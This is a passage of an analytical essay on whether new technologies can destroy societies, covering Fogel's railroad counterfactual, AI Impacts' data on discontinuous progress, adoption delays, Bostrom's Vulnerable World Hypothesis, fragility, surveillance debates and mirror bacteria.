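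The result of the test depends on exactly what is removed. Without Bell, the world still gets a telephone from Gray, but it doesn't get one if nobody knows how to send speech along a wire. The test can also mislead when two causes are each enough to produce the same result. If the cannon and the trebuchet could each have ended the use of castles, removing only one of them would not have changed the outcome, so the test would wrongly rule out both as causes.

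The best-known test of this kind is the economist Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians believed that railroads had made the growth of the nineteenth-century American economy possible. Fogel accepted that railroads had beaten canals and rivers, and his earlier article, *Railroads in American Economic Growth*, called their victory "beyond dispute". But a technology can displace its rivals while being only slightly better. To measure the railroads' advantage, he modeled the American economy of 1890 as if they had never been built.

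In this America, freight travelled by wagon to a river or canal, then by water. Wagons were so expensive that Fogel thought farming would be profitable only within about 40 miles of a navigable waterway. Even so, National Review reports that 76 per cent of the country's farmland lay within that distance of waterways that were in use in 1890 or had been abandoned by then. Fogel also considered the effect of digging another 5,000 miles of canals.

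Fogel then calculated what he called the social saving:

social saving = cost of moving the same freight without railroads − actual cost of moving it

For example, if freight cost $60 million to move by rail and would have cost $100 million by water and wagon, the saving is $40 million, or 4 per cent of national product in an economy that produces $1 billion a year. Fogel's estimate for 1890 was at most 5 per cent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*. The economic historian Tim Leunig describes this work as the pioneering use of social savings to measure technological change.

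Many historians disliked this approach. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* says traditional historians saw such imagined worlds as close to science fiction. This objection is weak, because anyone who calls the railroads indispensable is already making a claim about an America without them. Fogel at least made his version explicit enough for others to check.

The criticisms of his arithmetic are more serious. Shipping rates in 1890 came from waterways that shared the freight with railroads, and boats might have charged more if they had carried everything, which would make the true saving larger than he calculated. But the formula also assumes that Americans would have sent the same goods over the same routes, when many would have farmed or built factories closer to the water, which would make the saving smaller.

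Perhaps the biggest problem is that the formula counts only cheaper transport. Railroads also opened larger markets, which let productive firms expand and drew workers and money to places where they produced more. A working paper from December 2019 estimated these gains using county and industry data from 1860 to 1880. According to ITIF (2020), an American technology-policy think tank, the paper's main results were that doubling a county's access to railroads raised manufacturing productivity by 43.2 per cent, and that without railroads GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8 per cent lower.

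The two estimates differ by a factor of about five, so the result of a removal test depends heavily on what the researcher counts. If the economy had grown by 4 per cent a year with or without railroads, their absence would have delayed it by about sixteen months on Fogel's estimate of 5 per cent, and by about seven years on the later study's estimate of 24.8 per cent. The real delay could have been longer, since smaller markets might also have slowed growth.

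## Sudden jumps in a technology and sudden changes in a society

American railroads took about sixty years to grow into the network that Fogel studied, which gave canal owners and farmers time to adjust. The fourth premise concerns discoveries whose effects come faster than a society can adapt. A machine can improve suddenly while the society around it changes slowly or stays the same. The usual evidence for the premise, a machine such as the atomic bomb that suddenly outdid everything before it, therefore doesn't by itself show that a society changed suddenly.

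### Measuring a jump

To judge whether progress in AI was likely to be abrupt, the research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt progress in older technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports the results for 37 trends (38 according to its summary), such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of where its earlier rate of progress would have taken it, and five more clearly put one ahead by ten to a hundred years. Another 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too noisy or too poorly recorded to be sure.

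The researchers expressed each jump in years of past progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine has arrived 95 years early:

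jump in years = (new value − last value) / yearly progress − years since the last value

This works for a trend that rises in a straight line. If the trend is exponential, the calculation counts doublings instead of units.

Explosives show how much that choice matters. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. The highest value rose from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, then to about 4,500 with the atomic bomb in 1945. On an exponential trend, the first rise was one doubling every 500 years, so the 11.1 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. On a straight line, the first rise was 0.0015 a year, so the same gain would have taken about three million years.

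AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years. It also assumes exponential growth, but it starts with gunpowder in about 800 and ends in 1942 with hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before nuclear weapons. Hexanitrobenzene had a relative effectiveness of 1.85, so the doubling time is about 605 years instead of 500. At that rate, 11.2 doublings would take about 6,800 years, so most of the difference between the two estimates comes from rounding the dates and values.

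These figures show only how far the bomb lay outside the earlier trend. They are not forecasts of when chemists would have matched it, because chemists could have worked for three million years without making a chemical explosive that strong.

### Ten clear jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives these sizes for the ten clear jumps of more than a century:

| Jump | Measure | Years of past progress |
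|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
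| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Most of these jumps did not change the social order. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres high, while the tallest earlier structure in the data was 13 metres. The pyramid displayed the power of Egypt's kings and did not obviously weaken that power. Within about a century, later kings had built a pyramid 146.5 metres high, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

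The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away with the Paris Gun, whose shells rose some 42 kilometres. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gunners could not aim at anything smaller than a city. The German monarchy fell that November, but few people would attribute its fall to the gun.

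The atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile are more serious candidates. They changed how states threaten each other, but the American and Soviet governments kept their basic institutions for decades after building these weapons.

Some inventions that more plausibly changed society show little sign of a sudden jump in these results. Grace found no clear jump from the printing press, and no clear sudden fall in syphilis deaths after penicillin. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have put the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend, but American cotton production grew just as fast before it as after.

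The printing press seems to have had its effect by speeding up the growth of book production. According to AI Impacts, European book production had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43 years shortly after printing arrived. Over two centuries, the slower rate multiplies output by about 4 and the faster one by about 25. That difference could affect a society far more than a single jump, but the society would also have several generations to adapt.

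Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further rapid progress, even when the first machine does little.

### Why jumps occur

The atomic bomb relied on a new physical effect. Grace (2015) points out in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions draw on a different force from chemical ones and release far more energy. The weakest nuclear source in her comparison holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one, with nothing in between.

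But a new effect does not always cause a jump. Jet engines could drive a car much faster than piston engines could, yet the first jet cars to take the land speed record beat it only slightly. Engineers then improved them quickly. Grace thinks the atomic bomb had no weak first version because a chain reaction dies out below a critical mass of uranium or plutonium.

A commenter on her post disputed this. The United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield as low as ten tons of TNT, and poor-quality plutonium can also produce a weak explosion. The commenter suggested that the scarcity of uranium and plutonium, along with what the military wanted, might explain why no weak bomb came first. This is plausible, since a government with enough material for only a few bombs had little reason to use it on a weak one.

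Steady progress can also produce a sudden jump when a technology must pass a threshold before it can be used. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached by 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft could not fly that far until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in a single day after sixteen years of gradual improvement in aircraft.

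Missiles had a similar threshold, because a rocket that coasts most of the way across an ocean has to start very fast. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast this jump. A sudden change in one measure may therefore be predictable well in advance from another.

Unusual spending is a third cause. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, surely far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace's explanation for the *Great Eastern* is simply that Brunel thought it would be good. Building a very large ship mostly took money and ambition, so its size is weak evidence of new engineering knowledge.

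Jumps were most common in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts counted 4.6 jumps per trend for such features, including uncertain jumps, and 0.7 for everything else. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones. If this is right, jumps tend to occur where a society has less at stake.

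### Choosing the measure and the trend

The same invention can be a huge jump on one measure and no jump on another. Measured by explosive power per dollar, the atomic bomb was not clearly an improvement. In 2014 prices, AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough and biased against the bomb, since the TNT figure leaves out the casing and the other parts of a conventional weapon.

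Explosive power by weight rose abruptly in 1945, which mattered because one aircraft could now destroy a city. Before looking for jumps, a researcher has to choose the measure connected to what the society depends on. Otherwise, someone who wants to find or deny a jump can usually pick a measure that supports their view.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend assumed. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on the even steeper curve that British warships had been following. The Eiffel Tower was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time.

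A steady technical trend can also hide a sudden shock to people who had no part in it. European shipbuilders improved ocean-going ships over generations, but the peoples of Mexico encountered the results all at once.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its finding that 32 per cent of them had at least one large, clear jump is at best an upper limit on how common such jumps are. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. This gives 4 in 50, which he rounds to about 10 per cent.

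For technologies with a big jump, Sempere found an average wait of 88 years, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1 per cent chance a year. Combined with the 10 per cent, it gives any one technology about a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a large, clear jump. He made most of his judgements quickly from Wikipedia articles, and he suspects that his interest in jumps led him to see too many.

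Even so, the estimate helps test the fourth premise. If each technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump in any year, a society that uses 50 technologies would see one about every 20 years. If such jumps usually destroyed societies, no modern state could have kept its order for a century.

### Three delays

A discovery changes a society's institutions in three stages, each of which can take decades. Someone has to turn it into a working device, people have to use the device widely enough to matter, and the institutions have to give way.

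Cannon followed the discovery of gunpowder by about four centuries, and the atomic bomb followed the discovery of fission by less than seven years. For electricity, the delay was about fifty years. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current in a wire, and according to the history site HNN, New York and London had generating stations by 1881.

The second delay is often longer than people expect. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) notes one reason: the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, though improvements tend to follow quickly. In 1900, about twenty years after the light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David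 cited in *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electrification to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned shafts and belts on every floor at the same speed. Owners built multi-story factories around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. Many owners who bought electric motors just used them to turn the old shafts, which saved little.

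The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a steam plant that still ran well. The new designs appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and metalworking, which were building factories anyway. David (1989) remarks that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Electrification had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

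Electricity did not spread unusually slowly. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though they adopted newer technologies sooner. That average is longer than a generation, and an order must disappear within a generation to count as destroyed.

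The third delay, from use to institutional change, is the hardest to assign dates to, because institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. A factory owner can rebuild in a year, but laws on property or military service may last for generations after a new machine has made them awkward. A society may also keep the institution and change how it uses the machine instead.

Slow adoption of a discovery protects a society more than a long delay before its first use. A discovery could lie unused for four centuries and then destroy a society in twenty years. The delay helps only if someone sees the danger and acts on it. When adoption is slow, people can watch the effects in one industry or region before they spread.

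### When the delay is short

A sudden jump in a technology is most plausibly followed by rapid social change when only a few users are needed to bring that change about. Electric power could not transform manufacturing until thousands of owners had separately decided to rebuild their factories. By contrast, one government built the atomic bomb and a single aircrew could deliver it, and the bomb destroyed two cities less than four weeks after its first test.

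A new device also takes effect sooner if it can use what already exists. After the *Great Eastern* landed the second Atlantic cable in 1866, operators seem to have begun sending messages in less than a day, because both continents already had telegraph lines on land. The bomb had this advantage only in part, because it travelled in an existing type of aircraft, but about 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

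Strong rivalry can lead a state to accept such costs. The American government paid for those factories because it feared Germany would get the bomb first, and it pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once to save time. A factory owner who waited ten years to electrify might lose some profit, but a government at war could not assume it had ten years. Rivalry also makes adoption harder to slow, since a state that holds back may only give its enemy a lead.

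## The argument that continued invention will eventually produce a fatal technology

The third premise is that a society will encounter a discovery that makes its order unworkable. Large jumps are rare in any one technology, but people keep inventing new technologies, and a small risk adds up if they take it often enough. Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, published in 2019, is based on this idea.

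### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and any black ones would destroy civilisation. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

In its informal version, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The precise version is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

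- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states believe their vital security interests are at stake.
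- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Anarchy in this sense is a matter of degree. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. A society can survive that failure rate when murderers have knives, but perhaps not if each murderer could destroy a city.

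Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. It sets no date by which a fatal technology must appear, so no number of safe inventions could refute it.

### Easy nukes

In his main thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 Szilard discovered a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

If Szilard kept quiet, other physicists would make the same discovery and publish it, but if he told them why they should stop, he would be spreading the secret himself. If he and Einstein persuaded Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, many physicists would lose their jobs and wonder what the government was hiding. Some would work it out, and some of those would tell their friends. Spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it anyway.

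The government could try to remove the materials instead. It couldn't realistically abolish metal, but it could ban glass production and seize batteries. Pieces of glass would still remain for decades, and some people would have hidden batteries before the police arrived. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would use what was left to destroy many cities.

In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities and ban glass and electricity. Informants and police raids enforce the ban, and people caught with forbidden materials may be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Even then, the knowledge would survive, and the danger would return once people relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

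Both versions end the existing order, so both count as destruction. The case also satisfies the fifth premise unusually well, because the discovery would overwhelm a healthy state as surely as a failing one. But physics does not allow such a bomb, so the thought experiment cannot show that a real black ball exists. It does show how much depended on the difficulty of producing material for a bomb, which nobody knew in 1933.

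### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much harm a single use does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, but a single success would devastate society if the same team could release a disease that killed billions.

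Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. States mostly control violence by punishing it afterwards, which fails against people who do not care about punishment and need to succeed only once.

A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, a strong incentive to cause mass destruction, even if their motives are ordinary. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". From about the mid-1960s, both superpowers could have retaliated after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find, and peace between them depended on the certainty of retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped relatively unharmed.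 Each government would then have had a reason to attack because it feared that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines a planet on which greenhouse gas emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. No driver or factory owner could cause the disaster alone, and none could prevent it by stopping. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of their annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population to take an action, even if that many people taking it would devastate civilisation. On the planet he imagines, ordinary economic life would destroy the climate on which farms and cities depend. If the institutions gave way gradually over a century, however, the loss would be too slow to count as destruction.

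The last type, Type-0, is a technology with a hidden danger that causes a catastrophe by accident. For example, a high-energy physics experiment might start a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have found the chance of this negligible, but Bostrom points out that their analysis could contain a mistake. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the yield.

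Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly ruled this out. If the atmosphere had been able to burn, and the calculations had contained an error like the one made before Castle Bravo, the first test would have ended human history. Institutions would have had no chance to respond, as in any Type-0 case.

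### The arithmetic

If each invention has a chance p of being a black ball, it has a chance 1 − p of being safe. The chance that n inventions are all safe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one black ball is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per invention | After 100 inventions | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

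When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by n, the expected number of black balls. The definition of an invention therefore matters little. Someone who counts 10,000 small improvements instead of 1,000 major inventions should also use a chance per invention about ten times smaller, and will get nearly the same answer.

The serious difficulty is that nobody knows p. Bostrom doesn't estimate it, and in the table, changing p by a factor of ten can turn a probable disaster into an unlikely one.

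The formula also assumes that p is the same for every invention and that the inventions are independent. If p is fixed above zero, the chance of at least one black ball approaches 100 per cent as inventions accumulate. This is why the argument can seem to prove that disaster is inevitable.

That conclusion fails if the urn might contain no black balls. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it has none, and a 50 per cent chance that one invention in 500 is black. The average risk per invention is still one in 1,000, but the chance of drawing a black ball within 1,000 inventions is about 43 per cent instead of 63, and it stays below 50 per cent however long people go on inventing.

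### Mapping inventions in advance

In Bostrom's urn analogy, no one can know the colour of the next ball before drawing it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), objects that real inventions are not random draws, because engineers build each technology out of existing ones, through steps that they can explain and justify. He therefore proposes mapping possible technologies as a branching tree, like the ones in strategy games, and using the map to find dangerous branches before anyone reaches them.

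He compares the task to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines might think it hopeless to look for one broken part among tens of thousands, but a good mechanic knows roughly how the groups of parts fit together and which ones tend to fail. Engineers already do something similar when they ask which machines the known laws of physics allow, even if nobody can build them yet.

Bostrom accepts part of this. He suggests giving the balls different textures, to represent the fact that people may have some clue to how harmful an invention will be before they make it, and tying some balls together with elastic, to represent how one invention leads to others. He would also discourage some lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, because a cheaper way to make bomb material would weaken one of the main barriers to building a bomb.

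The history of the atomic bomb partly supports both men. Ćirković notes that H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in a 1914 novel, which helped inspire Szilard. A map drawn that year could therefore have marked atomic weapons as a danger, but nobody could have marked fission, which determined how hard a bomb would be to make. A map is likely to be most useful for technologies that extend known science and least useful for accidental discoveries such as gunpowder.

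Identifying potentially fatal technologies in advance could also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that research into risks can increase them by spreading harmful knowledge, and a good list of such technologies would help anyone looking for one.

### Luck and new defences

Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck and gives little credit to policy. Ćirković replies that luck is notoriously hard to prove. Suppose that humanity has already made 1,000 inventions that could have been black balls. If the risk per invention were one in 100, humanity would have had only a 0.004 per cent chance of avoiding them all, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. The chance would be 37 per cent at a risk of one in 1,000 and 90 per cent at one in 10,000, so a clean record is unsurprising in either case. Yet over the next 1,000 inventions, the chance of at least one black ball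 would be 63 per cent at the higher of these two risks and 10 per cent at the lower.

Even this calculation is generous to the record, because most past inventions were too harmless to be a real test.

Nuclear weapons are the best modern test of this argument, but experts disagree about how likely they were to cause a war. Bostrom cites John F. Kennedy's belief that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. He also notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, both prominent scholars of international security, think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. If they are right, avoiding one took much less luck than Bostrom suggests.

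People also invent defences. Michael Nielsen (2024), of the Astera Institute, sees the general problem as supplying enough safety to keep up with what science makes possible. Vaccines and disease monitoring do this for some dangers. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability ends once protection becomes effective and affordable. He recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

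If defences neutralised nine out of ten black balls in time, a risk of one in 1,000 per invention would fall to one in 10,000. The chance of disaster over 1,000 inventions would drop from 63 to 10 per cent. It would climb back to 63 per cent after 10,000 inventions, so a fixed level of defence would only delay disaster.

Defences that keep improving can limit the total risk. If the risk from each invention starts at one in 10,000 and halves after every 1,000 inventions, the total chance of drawing a black ball levels off at about 18 per cent, even if invention never stops. Continued invention therefore doesn't have to end in disaster, but this requires protection to improve indefinitely, which nobody can guarantee. Bostrom thinks that some weapons may have no adequate defence even in a world that has invented nearly everything it can. Even an adequate defence may be too late if it arrives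 a year after the weapon.

### Fragility without a black ball

Civilisation might also collapse without inventing a single fatal technology. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that harmless inventions can accumulate into a system so interdependent that one shock brings it down. He proposes adding this to Bostrom's four types of vulnerability.

His simplest model has the same form as the urn calculation. If a system needs all of its parts and each can fail independently, the chance that the system fails is one minus the chance that every part works. With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. If each part had an independent backup that was just as reliable, a part and its backup would fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average, and the system's annual risk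 would be about 1 per cent.

In practice, backups often share a weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. If every backup fails whenever the original does, the risk for the system in the example goes back to 63 per cent.

Manheim also compares old and modern farms. A family farm once needed a few people, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and many farms can lose the same service at once. Returning to the older methods becomes harder each decade as farmers discard equipment and experienced workers leave.

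Markets may not correct this, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns, even if its failure causes far greater losses for the rest of society. It therefore spends less on reliability than society would want. Moderate spending can even make matters worse, because if small failures become rare, engineers may build much larger and more tightly connected systems before anyone notices the danger.

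Manheim says all this would end in a general collapse only if people could not return to simpler systems, failures were rare enough for complexity to build up, and a failure either spread or struck many systems at once. He thinks there is some evidence for each condition, but that the risk is probably not yet critical. He acknowledges that computer networks are an apparent counterexample, because their designers planned for faults and the networks cope well with the faults the designers expected.

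Manheim's argument supports Bostrom's broader worry but weakens the claim that a single discovery could destroy a society. If civilisation fell because thousands of useful inventions had come to depend on one another, the last one added would at most have triggered the collapse. The remedies also differ, because watching individuals for signs of malice does not reduce the risk from a shared supplier. Spare capacity and simpler backups would help, and would be worth having even if no single invention could destroy civilisation.

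### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom rejects halting all technological development as unrealistic and ruinous. He concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both, depending on the type of vulnerability.

He describes what the policing might involve: a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers can send police or a drone to investigate. He calculates that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks governments might have to build such a system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave only days or even hours to respond.

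Bostrom admits that the system could protect tyrants from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise his proposal as the most dramatic example of scholars adopting the language of security without asking who would use the resulting powers. They argue that a threat is direct and close, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, so emergency powers justified only by risks could extend to everything and never end. They also fear that the measures would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

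Ćirković thinks they misread Bostrom, whose measures grow with the size of the threat. But he himself objects that surveillance may create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so oppressive policing could increase the danger, and he recommends deradicalisation instead. A fictional character is weak evidence for this, though the mechanism is plausible.

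Deradicalisation also has limits. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, explains that in many of these scenarios one remaining person could be enough to destroy it.

These objections do not show that the hypothesis is false, because the danger could be real even if every remedy were harmful. But they affect what counts as survival. A democracy that made every citizen wear a camera and handed its army to a world government might keep its whole population alive. If it lost its institutions within a generation and never recovered them, it would still have been destroyed as a political order, and the discovery that prompted these measures would be part of the explanation.

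### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which no one has yet made, are a possible black ball that scientists have already identified. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

A mirror organism would be built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warn that immune systems, which rely heavily on the shapes of molecules, might largely fail to respond to such an organism. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The 38 researchers cannot rule out an invasive mirror organism that causes lethal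 infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

The warning is more credible partly because some of the researchers who gave it had regarded making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most were sceptical at first that the risks could be serious. According to Think Global Health's *Mirror life*, an article by members of the group, the signatories include two Nobel laureates, and the organisms could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

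Adamala and colleagues acknowledge some of the reasons for doubt and call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Mirror bacteria would have trouble using many of the nutrients that ordinary life produces, which might keep them from spreading. The experimental evidence on immunity comes from separate mirror molecules, which cannot grow or compete as an organism does. The obvious way to settle the question would be to make the organism, which the researchers want to prevent.

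Mirror bacteria do not fit neatly into one of Bostrom's types. An accidental release by scientists who believed the organism harmless would have been a Type-0 disaster, but the warning has made the danger much better known. Deliberate misuse would be closer to Type-1, although for now the work is far too difficult for a small group. Ćirković can fairly count the case as a success for foresight, since researchers recognised the danger at least a decade early. It is weaker evidence that scientists are ordinarily cautious, because some laboratories had begun work toward mirror organisms before anyone had analysed the risks thoroughly.

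Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. Safeguards can fail, and other people could repeat the work without them. The group wants governments not to permit research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and funders not to support it. It wants work on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to useful medicines, to continue. These proposals were meant for discussion and were not binding. Several of the researchers helped plan meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. *Mirror bacteria report* (2024) describes the meetings as a chance to scrutinise the findings and discuss prevention.

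Mirror bacteria are relatively easy to give up. Adamala and colleagues expect few benefits from them, and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. A dangerous technology that also promised cheap energy or a decisive military advantage would be much harder to give up.

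## Societies unsettled by technologies from outside

Mirror bacteria would be global civilisation's own invention, whereas in most of the historical cases a technology reached a society from elsewhere. Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, and all his clear examples of destruction involve technology from outside. Besides the peoples whom Europeans conquered overseas, he mentions the Neanderthals and Denisovans, and thinks the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive them to extinction.

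An imported technology is usually more dangerous to a society than one it invented itself. A society that invents a technology starts with a crude version and has time to get used to it, as China did with weak gunpowder. A society that imports the same technology may first encounter it in its finished form and have no one who can repair or copy it. The people who bring it may also want land, labour or converts. Because the technology and its owners arrive together, it is hard to establish the fifth premise, that the discovery itself explains the society's end.

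### Easter Island

Bostrom gives two possible cases of self-destruction, Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde in what is now Colorado. He bases both on Jared Diamond's account in *Collapse* (2005) of people who cut down their own forests.

The Easter Island case has become much weaker since Diamond wrote. The island lost its palm forest, but Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued in *The Statues That Walked* (2011) that rats, which arrived with the first settlers and ate the palm nuts, did much of the damage. They also found little sign that the population crashed before Europeans came. In 2024 Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders in *Nature*. A population that shrinks sharply loses genetic variety, and they found no sign of such a loss from a seventeenth-century crash. Their results fit a small population that grew steadily until the nineteenth century.

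Easter Island's best-documented disaster began in 1862, when slave raiders from Peru carried off about 1,500 people. The few who returned brought smallpox, and by 1877 only 111 islanders remained. On this evidence, Easter Island is one of the societies that outsiders ruined.

### Steel axes on Cape York

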